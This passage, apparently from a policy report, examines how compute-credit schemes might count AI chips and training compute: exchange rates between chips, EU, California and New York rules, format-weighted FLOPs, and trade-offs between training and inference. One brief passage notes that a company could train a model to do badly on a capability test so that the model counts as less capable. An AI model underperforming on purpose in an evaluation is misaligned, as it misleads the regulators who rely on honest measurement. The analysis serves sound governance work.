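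Small differences in memory can matter a great deal in long sessions. A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, but Quilici and colleagues' eight-chip B300 server could keep nearly twice as many tokens in its fast cache as the B200 server (about 43 million against 22 million). The model's parameters take up the same space on both machines, so nearly all the extra memory is free for users' conversations.

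### Swapping H200s for GB300s

Suppose a company retires 10,000 H200s, which count as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and is allowed to replace them with GB300s. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to an 8-bit rate of about 5,000 teraFLOP/s, the company can install 4,000 of them. Each GB300 has the inference capacity of eight H200s, so the 4,000 can do the inference work of 32,000 H200s. The company's inference capacity is then 3.2 times what it was, although its official total hasn't changed.

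| What the new chips must match | GB300s allowed | Peak 8-bit compute afterwards | Modelled inference capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| Peak 8-bit rate | 4,000 | unchanged | 3.2 times |
| Inference Performance Index | 1,250 | 0.31 times | unchanged |

The result does not depend much on the assumed rating. Inference capacity would rise to 4 times its original level if a GB300 counted as 2 H100-equivalents, and to 2.7 times if it counted as 3. In the least favourable reading of the Kimi K3 test, where the GB300 reaches half its modelled throughput and the H200 reaches its full modelled throughput, capacity still rises by 60%.

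This exchange rate is wrong, but an auditor who counted the chips and checked their datasheets would find no problem. The company need not intend any evasion, since it would want the newer chips anyway. In the credit formula, r is 1 when both sides of the swap are measured in H100-equivalents, but it would have to be 0.31 to keep inference capacity constant.

Using the index as the only unit would create the opposite problem. The 1,250 GB300s allowed under it have less than a third of the peak arithmetic of the 10,000 H200s they replace. Peak arithmetic is a better guide to training than to inference, because training processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters. A company that instead exchanged 1,250 GB300s for 10,000 H200s would more than triple its peak arithmetic, though it would have to link far more chips to use it all for training.

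### Better exchange rates and their costs

**Energy** would probably be a worse unit than the H100-equivalent for this swap, although data centres already have electricity meters and a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever chip uses it. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 can support up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is a manufacturer's best case, but even with the index's lower factor of eight, and assuming that a GB300 draws twice as much power as an H200, a swap at constant power would quadruple inference capacity.

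A fixed amount of energy also allows more compute over time, as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Over the two years, its power grew ninefold and its compute about sixteenfold. The authority would have to forecast efficiency to set an energy limit, and tighten the limit regularly to account for these gains.

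It would also have to choose between rated power and metered power. In Golden and colleagues' tests, Nvidia's chips typically drew 45 to 60% of their rated maximum when generating text, while those from AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75 to 100%. A limit based on rated power would count a lot of electricity that Nvidia's customers never used.

A **discount** is the simplest correction to the existing unit. To stop the GB300 swap from raising inference capacity, the authority would have to withhold 69% of the credit. If the same discount applied to every swap, a company could replace 10,000 H100s with only about 3,100 H200s. Even if an H200 is 1.9 times as fast as an H100, as Nvidia says, those could do the inference work of only 5,900 H100s. Companies would avoid swaps like that one and keep making those for which even the discounted rate was too generous, much as the owners of lightly logged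 forests joined California's scheme. The authority could set a different discount for each pair of chips, but it would then need to know the correct exchange rates, and it could use those directly.

**Separate units for training and inference** deal with the cause of the problem. A company would have one total for training, in H100-equivalents, and another for inference, in units of the index, and no swap could raise either. But few companies would want to upgrade. For each GB300 it installed, a company at its inference limit would have to retire eight H200s, giving up 8 H100-equivalents of peak arithmetic to gain 2.5. It might still do so to save electricity or floor space, but it would lose much of its ability to train models.

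The authority could soften this by letting companies assign chips to one purpose, so that a GB300 used only for training would not count towards the inference total. Because the same GB300 can do both, someone would then have to check what the chips were doing, as well as count them and read their datasheet.

**Measured benchmarks** could replace both datasheets and models of performance. SemiAnalysis's benchmark is probably the most thorough one for agentic work. Quilici and colleagues say that its dataset cost more than $3 million, and the tests run continuously on over 1,000 chips drawing about 2 megawatts. An authority could afford this, but the results depend on the model, the software and the speed that users expect, which is a harder problem than the cost.

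Nvidia's published results show the effect of software on chip comparisons. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists an eight-chip B300 server as 20% faster than a B200 server on the language model DeepSeek R1. On Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images, the two servers are level, but the rack versions of these chips, the GB300 and GB200, differ by 39%. Different companies submitted the two tied results using different software, so the tie may be due more to the software than to the chips.

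The required speed can matter even more. NVIDIA (2026) compared its newest system, Vera Rubin, with the GB300 on Kimi K3, requiring at least 50 tokens a second for each user. Thirty-two Vera Rubin chips served 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens a second, while 48 GB300s served 48 requests and produced 2,210. Vera Rubin therefore produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per chip. Epoch AI's index puts the gain per chip at about 2.2 times. The Vera Rubin result is provisional, and much of the gap probably arises because a GB300 can reach that speed on so large a model only by serving very few users. A lower speed requirement would give a very different but equally valid exchange rate.

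A trading scheme would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Chip makers want to show their products at their fastest, and according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, they often submit software built for the benchmark that does not reflect real use. Forkast reports that the firm Artificial Analysis developed AA-AgentPerf with Nvidia. In a swap, though, the company wants a high rating for the chips it gives up and a low one for the chips it installs, because a low rating lets it install more. An authority could guard against this by using the best published result for the new chip, even if that result overstates the chip's performance in real use. This would work less well against a company whose private software outperformed any published result.

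Any of these rates would need periodic revision, because software keeps changing what a chip can do. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that new software made the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months on tasks that need quick responses. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on one measure of performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when software improvements put the B200 ahead. A table revised once a year would often be wrong, and its ratings would be least reliable for the newest chips.

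Each time the authority revises an exchange rate, it has to decide whether the new rate applies to swaps already made. Suppose it first counts a GB300 as four H200s for inference and lets a company replace 10,000 H200s with 2,500 GB300s. Better software then makes each GB300 equal to eight H200s, so the company has twice the capacity that the authority meant to allow. If the new rate applies only to later swaps, the company keeps the surplus for the life of the chips. Epoch AI found that developers kept training frontier models on a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release. If the new rate also applies to earlier swaps, the company has to switch off 1,250 GB300s that it bought in good faith.

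Credits that expire after a fixed term, say two years, would be a reasonable compromise. When it bought the chips, the company would know that the authority would rate them again, and could account for that risk in the price it paid. But it would have a reason to hold back its best software until just after the rating.

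## Adding up different training methods

Even with a fair exchange rate between chips, an authority would have to decide which chip operations count as training. Developers build a model in several stages, and much of the computing may go into other models that help to train it. Current laws count different parts of this work, and one proposal would count almost all of it. For the example model below, the largest compute total is more than 40 times the smallest.

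### What each method costs

Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, takes the usual six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning continues the training with the same number of operations per token but on a smaller, selected set of examples, so it usually adds little to the total.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing an attempt is inference, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six. If the developer learns from every attempt, the total is eight. If it generates ten attempts for each one it keeps, the total is 26 for every token the model learns from, including 20 for writing the attempts. In that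 case, a rule that counted only the operations that adjust the model would miss 77% of the compute.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) and can end up with similar abilities. Suppose a company trains a teacher with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company discards half of them. It trains a student with 50 billion parameters on the remaining 1 trillion tokens and 9 trillion tokens of older human writing, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student uses the least compute of the three steps, and training the teacher uses 40 times as much.

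### Weighting operations by number format

David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a common unit in 2023, in a post listed on AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page. His aim was to prevent accidents during training, and he did not design the unit for trading. Above one limit, inspectors would have to watch a training run, and above a higher limit the run would be forbidden by default. He measured both limits in "standard FLOPs", which give each multiplication a weight that depends on the length of the numbers:

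| Number format | Weight |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.7 |
| 8-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 |

The weights reflect the idea that a multiplication with shorter, less precise numbers contributes less to the model's training. Dalrymple offered them as examples, open to negotiation. He wanted the final values to come from experiments that repeat a training run in different number formats and compare perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

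Suppose a company planned 100 units of 16-bit operations and performs the same number in 4-bit format. Its total falls from 120 to 70, or by about 42%, although it does just as much arithmetic. (The 42% assumes that every operation gets the lower weight. About half of the operations in training are additions, which the proposal doesn't mention, and if those kept the 16-bit weight the total would fall by only 21%.)

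This is a real reduction if the weights are right, because the company gets a weaker model. If they are wrong, the company gains from the error. At a limit of 120 standard units, it could perform 171 units of 4-bit operations. If each of these were worth 0.9 standard units, the company would get the equivalent of 154 standard units, 29% more than the limit was meant to allow. On a chip that doubles its speed each time the length of the numbers is halved, the 171 units would also take only 43% of the time that 100 units take in 16-bit format.

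Current laws avoid this problem by giving every operation the same weight. The European Commission tells developers to ignore the number format, and the laws in California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations" whatever their format. Under these rules, a company can't lower its count by switching to 4-bit numbers. But a company limited to a fixed number of operations would have a reason to use longer numbers than it needs, since the extra precision wouldn't count toward the limit.

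The number format can still affect the calculation when all operations are weighted equally. The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In its example, a model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training in 8-bit format for the same time and at the same utilisation would have involved twice as many operations. Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder, because chips often run at a much lower share of their peak speed when generating text than when training on it, so a single utilisation figure for the whole project could be badly wrong.

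### Counting a model's whole history

Dalrymple's proposal also counts every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. If a company fine-tunes a model that was already a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, the total includes all three training runs and the training of any model that wrote some of the training data. A developer can stop tracing the history only at random numbers or at data that provably existed before September 2021.

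This rule stops a company from making a model look small by putting most of the computing into a teacher model. But it requires records that often don't exist. Newer web pages contain text written by many companies' models, usually without a label, so a developer that collects them can't know whose training compute to add. The Commission instead leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

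Even with perfect records, whole-history totals can't simply be added together. Suppose the company in the example uses its teacher to train ten students, each with its own synthetic data. Each student's history comes to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ten histories add up to 1.27 × 10²⁷. The company performed only 1.9 × 10²⁶, because it trained the teacher once. This overcounting doesn't matter for a safety threshold, which applies to one model at a time, but it would be a serious fault in a credit scheme. Cancelling the tenth student saves 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but crediting its whole history would count a reduction 18 times as large.

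### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. For that lower figure, the European Commission counts only the computing that directly adjusts the model's parameters. For the higher one, it counts all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

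| Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Training of a teacher used in distillation |
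| Other computing that improves the model | Training of separate models that score its answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The same reasoning should apply to failed attempts in reinforcement learning, though the Commission doesn't discuss them separately. More surprisingly, a developer has to count the compute used to train another model if it starts from that model's parameters, but not if it trains a new model on that model's answers.

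Anything the developer does to improve the model after release, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model and adds to the same compute total. An independent company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model in the higher category.

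Four independent companies could therefore each add 30% of the original compute, one after another. The final model would have 2.2 times the training compute of the original, but none of the four would have passed the one-third test. The Commission treats the test as an indication, so it could still decide that one of them had changed the model significantly. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed a model's abilities with far less compute than that.

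These details come from guidelines, which don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP as the lower figure at the end of that month. The numbers may change, since an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

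### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The text doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

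New York's RAISE Act originally covered distillation. According to JD Supra, it applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and to models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. The original bill text, published by the New York State Senate, based these costs on average US cloud prices at the start of training. As computing got cheaper, a model would have needed more operations to reach the same cost.

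The legislature then replaced this definition. The amended law drops both the cost test and the distillation rule and copies California's wording almost exactly, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change made compute simpler to count but removed the only one of these rules aimed directly at student models.

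In both states, a model keeps the compute from its original training when another company modifies it, but that company doesn't automatically take on a frontier developer's duties. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and California's law does the same. A company that adds a little fine-tuning to another company's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside both laws. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate test for this case. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

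The student from the earlier example gets a different total under each approach. The table assumes all arithmetic was in 8-bit format, so one operation counts as one standard FLOP.

| Rule | What it includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The student's own training | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, for the 10²⁵ threshold | The student's training and the text the teacher wrote | 7 × 10²⁴ |
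| Causal history | Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |

(An official might read the state laws broadly enough to include the teacher's text, which would raise the first total to 7 × 10²⁴.)

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use their compute counts to decide which developers have duties, and neither gives credit for a lower total. If a credit scheme used one of the legal counts, companies could earn credits by shifting compute to whatever the count leaves out. Suppose a company would have trained the student directly with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but uses the teacher instead and never releases it. A scheme that applied the EU count to released models would record a cut of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the company's actual compute had risen more than sixfold.

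A credit scheme should instead count each operation once, in the period when the company performs it, whichever model it helps to train. The teacher's training is then counted when it happens, and cancelling a student earns credit only for the compute the student would have used. A developer could still cut its own training by using a rival's model as the teacher, and its accounts would show a real fall in compute even though its own model lost little or no ability.

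### What an operation buys

If better algorithms double the value of training compute every nine months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a fixed threshold loosens quickly. California enacted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in September 2025, and the state's first review of the definition is due 15 months later, by 1 January 2027. A model trained then with just under 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in September 2025.

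That result is sensitive to the rate. The figure would be 5.7 × 10²⁶ if the value of compute doubled every six months and 2.4 × 10²⁶ if it doubled every 12 months. An authority that wanted to correct for algorithmic progress would have to choose a rate, and after 15 months a modest disagreement about the doubling time would change the correction by more than a factor of two.

A single rate for the whole industry would also be wrong for most companies. Suppose one developer's private methods make each of its operations worth two of a rival's. If the rival sells it ten units of training allowance, the total number of permitted operations stays the same, but those ten units now produce as much as 20 would have for the rival. Such sales are likely because the company that gets more from each unit can afford to pay more for it. The industry would therefore stay within a limit on raw operations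 while its capabilities grew faster than they would have without trading.

Progress can also change the exchange rate between training methods. If someone finds a way to get the same improvement from half as much reinforcement learning, each operation of reinforcement learning contributes twice as much as before, while each operation of pre-training contributes the same. A given cut in pre-training should then allow only half as much additional reinforcement learning. A single annual correction for "algorithms" would not account for this change in the relative value of the two methods.

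### Measuring capability instead

A capability-adjusted unit would try to account for all of these differences at once. An authority could publish a standard training method and measure how models trained that way improve with more compute. It would then test each new model and estimate how much compute the standard method would have needed to reach the same score. If a company used 10²⁵ FLOP and matched a standard model trained with 4 × 10²⁵, each of its operations would count as four. A capable student model would get a high total even if the records omitted its teacher's training.

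Dalrymple's weights for number formats are a small version of this idea. They are feasible because a researcher can repeat a training run and change only the format. No one can do that for every combination of data, algorithm and teacher model, so the full version has to rely on tests of the finished model.

The answer would depend on the test. A model with a lot of reinforcement learning on maths might match a standard model trained with ten times its compute on a maths test, but only one trained with twice its compute on a general knowledge test. The company would also want a low score, since that would use up less of its allowance. It could delay the last stage of training until after the test, or train the model to do badly on the test.

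Another obstacle is that a developer can get a test score only after it has used the compute, whereas it can estimate its operations before it starts. Under SB 53, California's reviewers must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them. The problem is worse for offset credits, because a reduction often means that a model never gets built. The authority can't test a cancelled model, so it would have to guess both how much compute the company would have used and how well the model would have performed.

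Testing every model would also be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that it would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. It also argues that alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent are even less closely related to performance than training compute is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends keeping compute as a first filter while updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time.

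EU law already combines a compute threshold with benchmark results. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced, but its developer can use benchmark results to argue that it is not. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. This approach works for deciding which developers have extra duties, since the Commission can examine one model and give a yes or no answer, but it doesn't produce a number of units that one company could sell to another.

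Capability tests are therefore more useful for correcting a limit than for replacing FLOP as the unit. Under a similar plan by Dalrymple, limits rise slightly every day on a published schedule, and a neutral international board can lower them by a quick vote when someone discovers a way to train with less compute. Compute is still counted in operations weighted by format, so an inspector can check the count against the chips and the time they ran. The board would still act late whenever a company kept its discovery secret.

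The company's records should also list pre-training, reinforcement learning, data generation and the training of teacher models separately, with the number format used for each. If the authority later found that one of them should have a higher weight, it could recalculate the old totals, much as researchers did for California's forest projects.

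## Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Even a complete count of training operations would leave out part of what makes an AI system capable. A developer can train a model with less compute and then use more inference compute on each question. On some tasks, its answers may be as good as those of a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. A scheme that credited the reduction in training compute would then reward a company whose system was still as capable on those tasks. How often that would happen depends on the exchange rate between training and inference compute, which researchers know only roughly.

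### How more inference makes up for less training

The simplest method is to make many attempts. Suppose a small model has a 1% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt. If it makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Automatic tests can pick out the working program, so the user gets what a much better model might have produced on its first try. This takes 300 times the inference compute of a single attempt by the small model.

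The method needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones that takes little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. When any correct program among all the attempts counted as a success, the success rate kept rising with more attempts. When the system could submit only ten programs, the gains levelled off because it did not always pick its best ones.

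A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it break a problem into steps and correct its own mistakes. Developers have sold models that do this, called "reasoning models", since late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that an ordinary model of similar size would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on some science and maths tests.

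Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute. A smaller model uses fewer operations per token, and a developer can make up for its size by training it on more text, which is called overtraining. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated from a published scaling law that 16 times the training compute can cut inference compute to a fifth with no loss of quality. Overtraining suits a company with many customers and has become normal. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes best use of their training compute.

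Overtraining makes it harder to set the baseline for a cut in training compute. A company that had planned an overtrained model could instead train a larger one on less text and get the same quality with up to 94% less training compute, though each answer would take five times as much compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the best way to train a model also depends on how many attempts the developer plans to generate for each question. An authority would therefore have to know how a company planned to use a model before it could say how much training compute the company would otherwise have used.

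### The published exchange rates

The most quoted rates come from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The paper estimates that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can cut training compute by a factor of about 100, and that abilities usually level off after that. In mathematics and coding, a developer who uses 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

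These were not new measurements. Villalobos and Atkinson had published both rates in 2023, along with a smaller exchange for ordinary language tasks:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per answer | Factor by which training can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 | about 10 |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or easier sub-tasks | 100 to 1,000 | about 100 |
| Coding and formal proofs, with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

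Pistillo and Villalobos use the rate for reasoning tasks as the general one, which is generous for tasks that depend mainly on knowing facts.

The 2023 rates are based on thin data from AlphaCode, a Google maths model called Minerva, programs that play the board game Hex, and some work on image models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not find enough data to estimate a rate for written chains of reasoning, now the most important technique. They also had low confidence in the largest exchange, because they had extended a fitted curve over twice the range of their data. On Minerva's easier maths problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. The 2025 paper adds a newer coding result, in which 1,000 times more inference was worth over 100 times more training, but this also came from repeated attempts.

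Even within one game, the rate varied. Weak Hex players needed about 40 times more search per move to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while players near perfect play needed only about 13 times more to make up for a 40-fold cut. A scheme based on the rate for weak systems would have badly underestimated how easily strong ones could replace training with search.

Ruiloba Portilla made a more recent estimate from public test results. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14. The increase in inference compute is probably smaller still. If a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, as is roughly true of efficiently trained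 models, the larger model uses about three times as much compute per token, so the smaller one needs only four or five times the inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training. However, the training figures for most closed models are outsiders' estimates, with errors large enough to change the result.

### What extra inference buys in recent models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a much more careful test of the inference side. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks using the same basic software. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. It was told whether each answer was right in only five of those runs. When a run grew long, a summary replaced the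 earlier parts so that the model could continue.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the test | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
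| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence about the exchange rate, because the usual limits were already high and the test less than doubled them. HealthBench is more informative, since raising the limit 625-fold brought almost no improvement. Splitting the tokens among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but someone asking for medical advice cannot easily tell which of ten answers is best.

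Checking also made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. Even the 8.3-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

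Newer models generally did more with a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. The test had only 12 problems, so different results on a few of them could change this pattern. The difference is clearer in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about two hours to 14. Over the past year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

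The same models gained less from repeated separate attempts, the technique behind the 2023 coding rate. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long run that used the same total. The 2023 rate may therefore be wrong for current models even if it was right for AlphaCode.

McFadyen and colleagues varied only inference compute, so their results don't give an exchange rate between training and inference. For that, they would have had to train otherwise similar models with different amounts of compute. Not every gain from a larger inference budget substitutes for training, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more inference compute because they take on longer jobs. AISI found that a job that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens,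 while an hour-long job takes millions. A model with more training would also need many tokens for the hour-long job.

A company that cut its training might also lose some of the newer models' skill at using large token budgets. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On the tau2-bench benchmark, the smaller one gained more. A cut in training might be easy to make up for on simple tasks but very hard on difficult ones, which would make the credit easier to justify for the abilities that worry regulators most.

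### When total compute falls

Suppose a company planned to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and use 10¹⁵ FLOP per query, but instead trains it with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per query. Training compute falls by a factor of 100, and inference compute per query rises by a factor of 300. This exchange is within the published range for reasoning tasks, so the model may be as capable on those tasks as the one originally planned.

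The company saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and spends an extra 2.99 × 10¹⁷ on each query. The savings last for:

(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁵) ≈ 331 million queries

| Queries answered | Total compute under the original plan (FLOP) | Total compute after the cut (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 331 million | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 billion | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 3.01 × 10²⁶ |
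| 100 billion | 2.00 × 10²⁶ | 3.00 × 10²⁸ |

At 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI would pass 331 million queries in a little over three hours. The break-even point is sensitive to the exchange rate, and would be a billion queries if inference compute had to rise 100-fold and 99 million if it had to rise 1,000-fold.

An offset credit would make this worse. With an exchange rate of 1 and no discount, the company would earn the right to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference, exactly enough to cover the extra work on the first 331 million queries. The credit would let the company recover the ability it was supposed to have given up. With the rate of 0.5 and the discount of 0.8 from the first section's example, the credit would still cover the extra work on 132 million queries.

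No value of r in the credit formula solves this. Replacing each unit of training takes three units of extra inference if the company answers a billion queries, but only 0.03 if it answers 10 million. The authority would have to know how many queries the company would answer and how many of them would need the extra compute.

### Fewer uses at the same level of ability

The company still loses capacity, because a fixed number of chips can now answer only one three-hundredth as many queries. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, emphasises this loss. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run many copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times the inference compute, the developer can apply the model to only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers,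 which would give society longer to prepare for them.

Whether a training cut deserves credit therefore depends on the danger the scheme is meant to reduce. The cut helps against sudden, widespread use even when the best answers are as good as before. It helps much less against someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as Ord's example of a person who has stolen a model and wants information about chemical or biological weapons. Villalobos and Atkinson add that AI companies could keep high-inference versions for their own research, which needs far fewer answers than a public service.

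Ord also warns that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. He estimates that ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times the inference compute would be worth 81 to 10,000 times the training compute, if the gains continue over that whole range.

There may well be a limit to how far inference compute can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that results levelled off in every period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any inference budget, which he thinks slightly weakens Ord's argument. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise puts the useful range of the exchange at a few orders of magnitude. Ord accepts that current techniques level off, but he expects companies to keep raising the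 limit. He notes that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support this, because the number of tokens that models can use productively has generally grown.

### Inference that becomes training data

A developer can also use a model's answers as synthetic training data, which Ord treats as a separate case with different consequences. The developer uses a lot of inference to get better answers than the model normally gives, then trains a successor to produce answers of that quality directly. It can repeat the process with the successor, which is called iterated distillation and amplification.

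DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by training on the results of its own searches. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of positions before each move. DeepMind then trained the program's network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who would win. The improved network guided the search in the next round of games. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. Its rating without search was 3,055, the level of a professional.

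In the earlier example, this would remove the limit of 331 million queries. The company could have its small model write 10 million answers at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and train a successor on the best of them. If the successor could give equally good answers for 10¹⁵ FLOP each, the company would need the extra inference compute only once, to generate the training data, instead of on every query.

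Counting those answers as ordinary inference would show a 99% cut in training compute. The EU's count includes private synthetic data, so it would show a cut of about 96%, excluding the small amount of compute used to train on the answers. Correctly counting the answers as training compute therefore makes little difference to the first round. It matters more for later rounds, because the company could run many more of them if it could use an inference credit to generate training data.

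Ord is unsure whether the method works for language models. It might stall after a few rounds, or work only in fields like mathematics where software can check the answers. As of October 2025, he had not seen a company succeed with it. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether companies are using it now, but he thinks the conditions for it are in place because inference has become much cheaper.

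The same answer can also both serve a customer and train a model. For example, a program that a model writes for a customer is good training data if it passes the customer's tests. A credit scheme would need a rule for answers that a company reports as inference and then trains on months later, such as counting their inference compute as training compute when the company first trains on them.

### Counting inference towards a threshold

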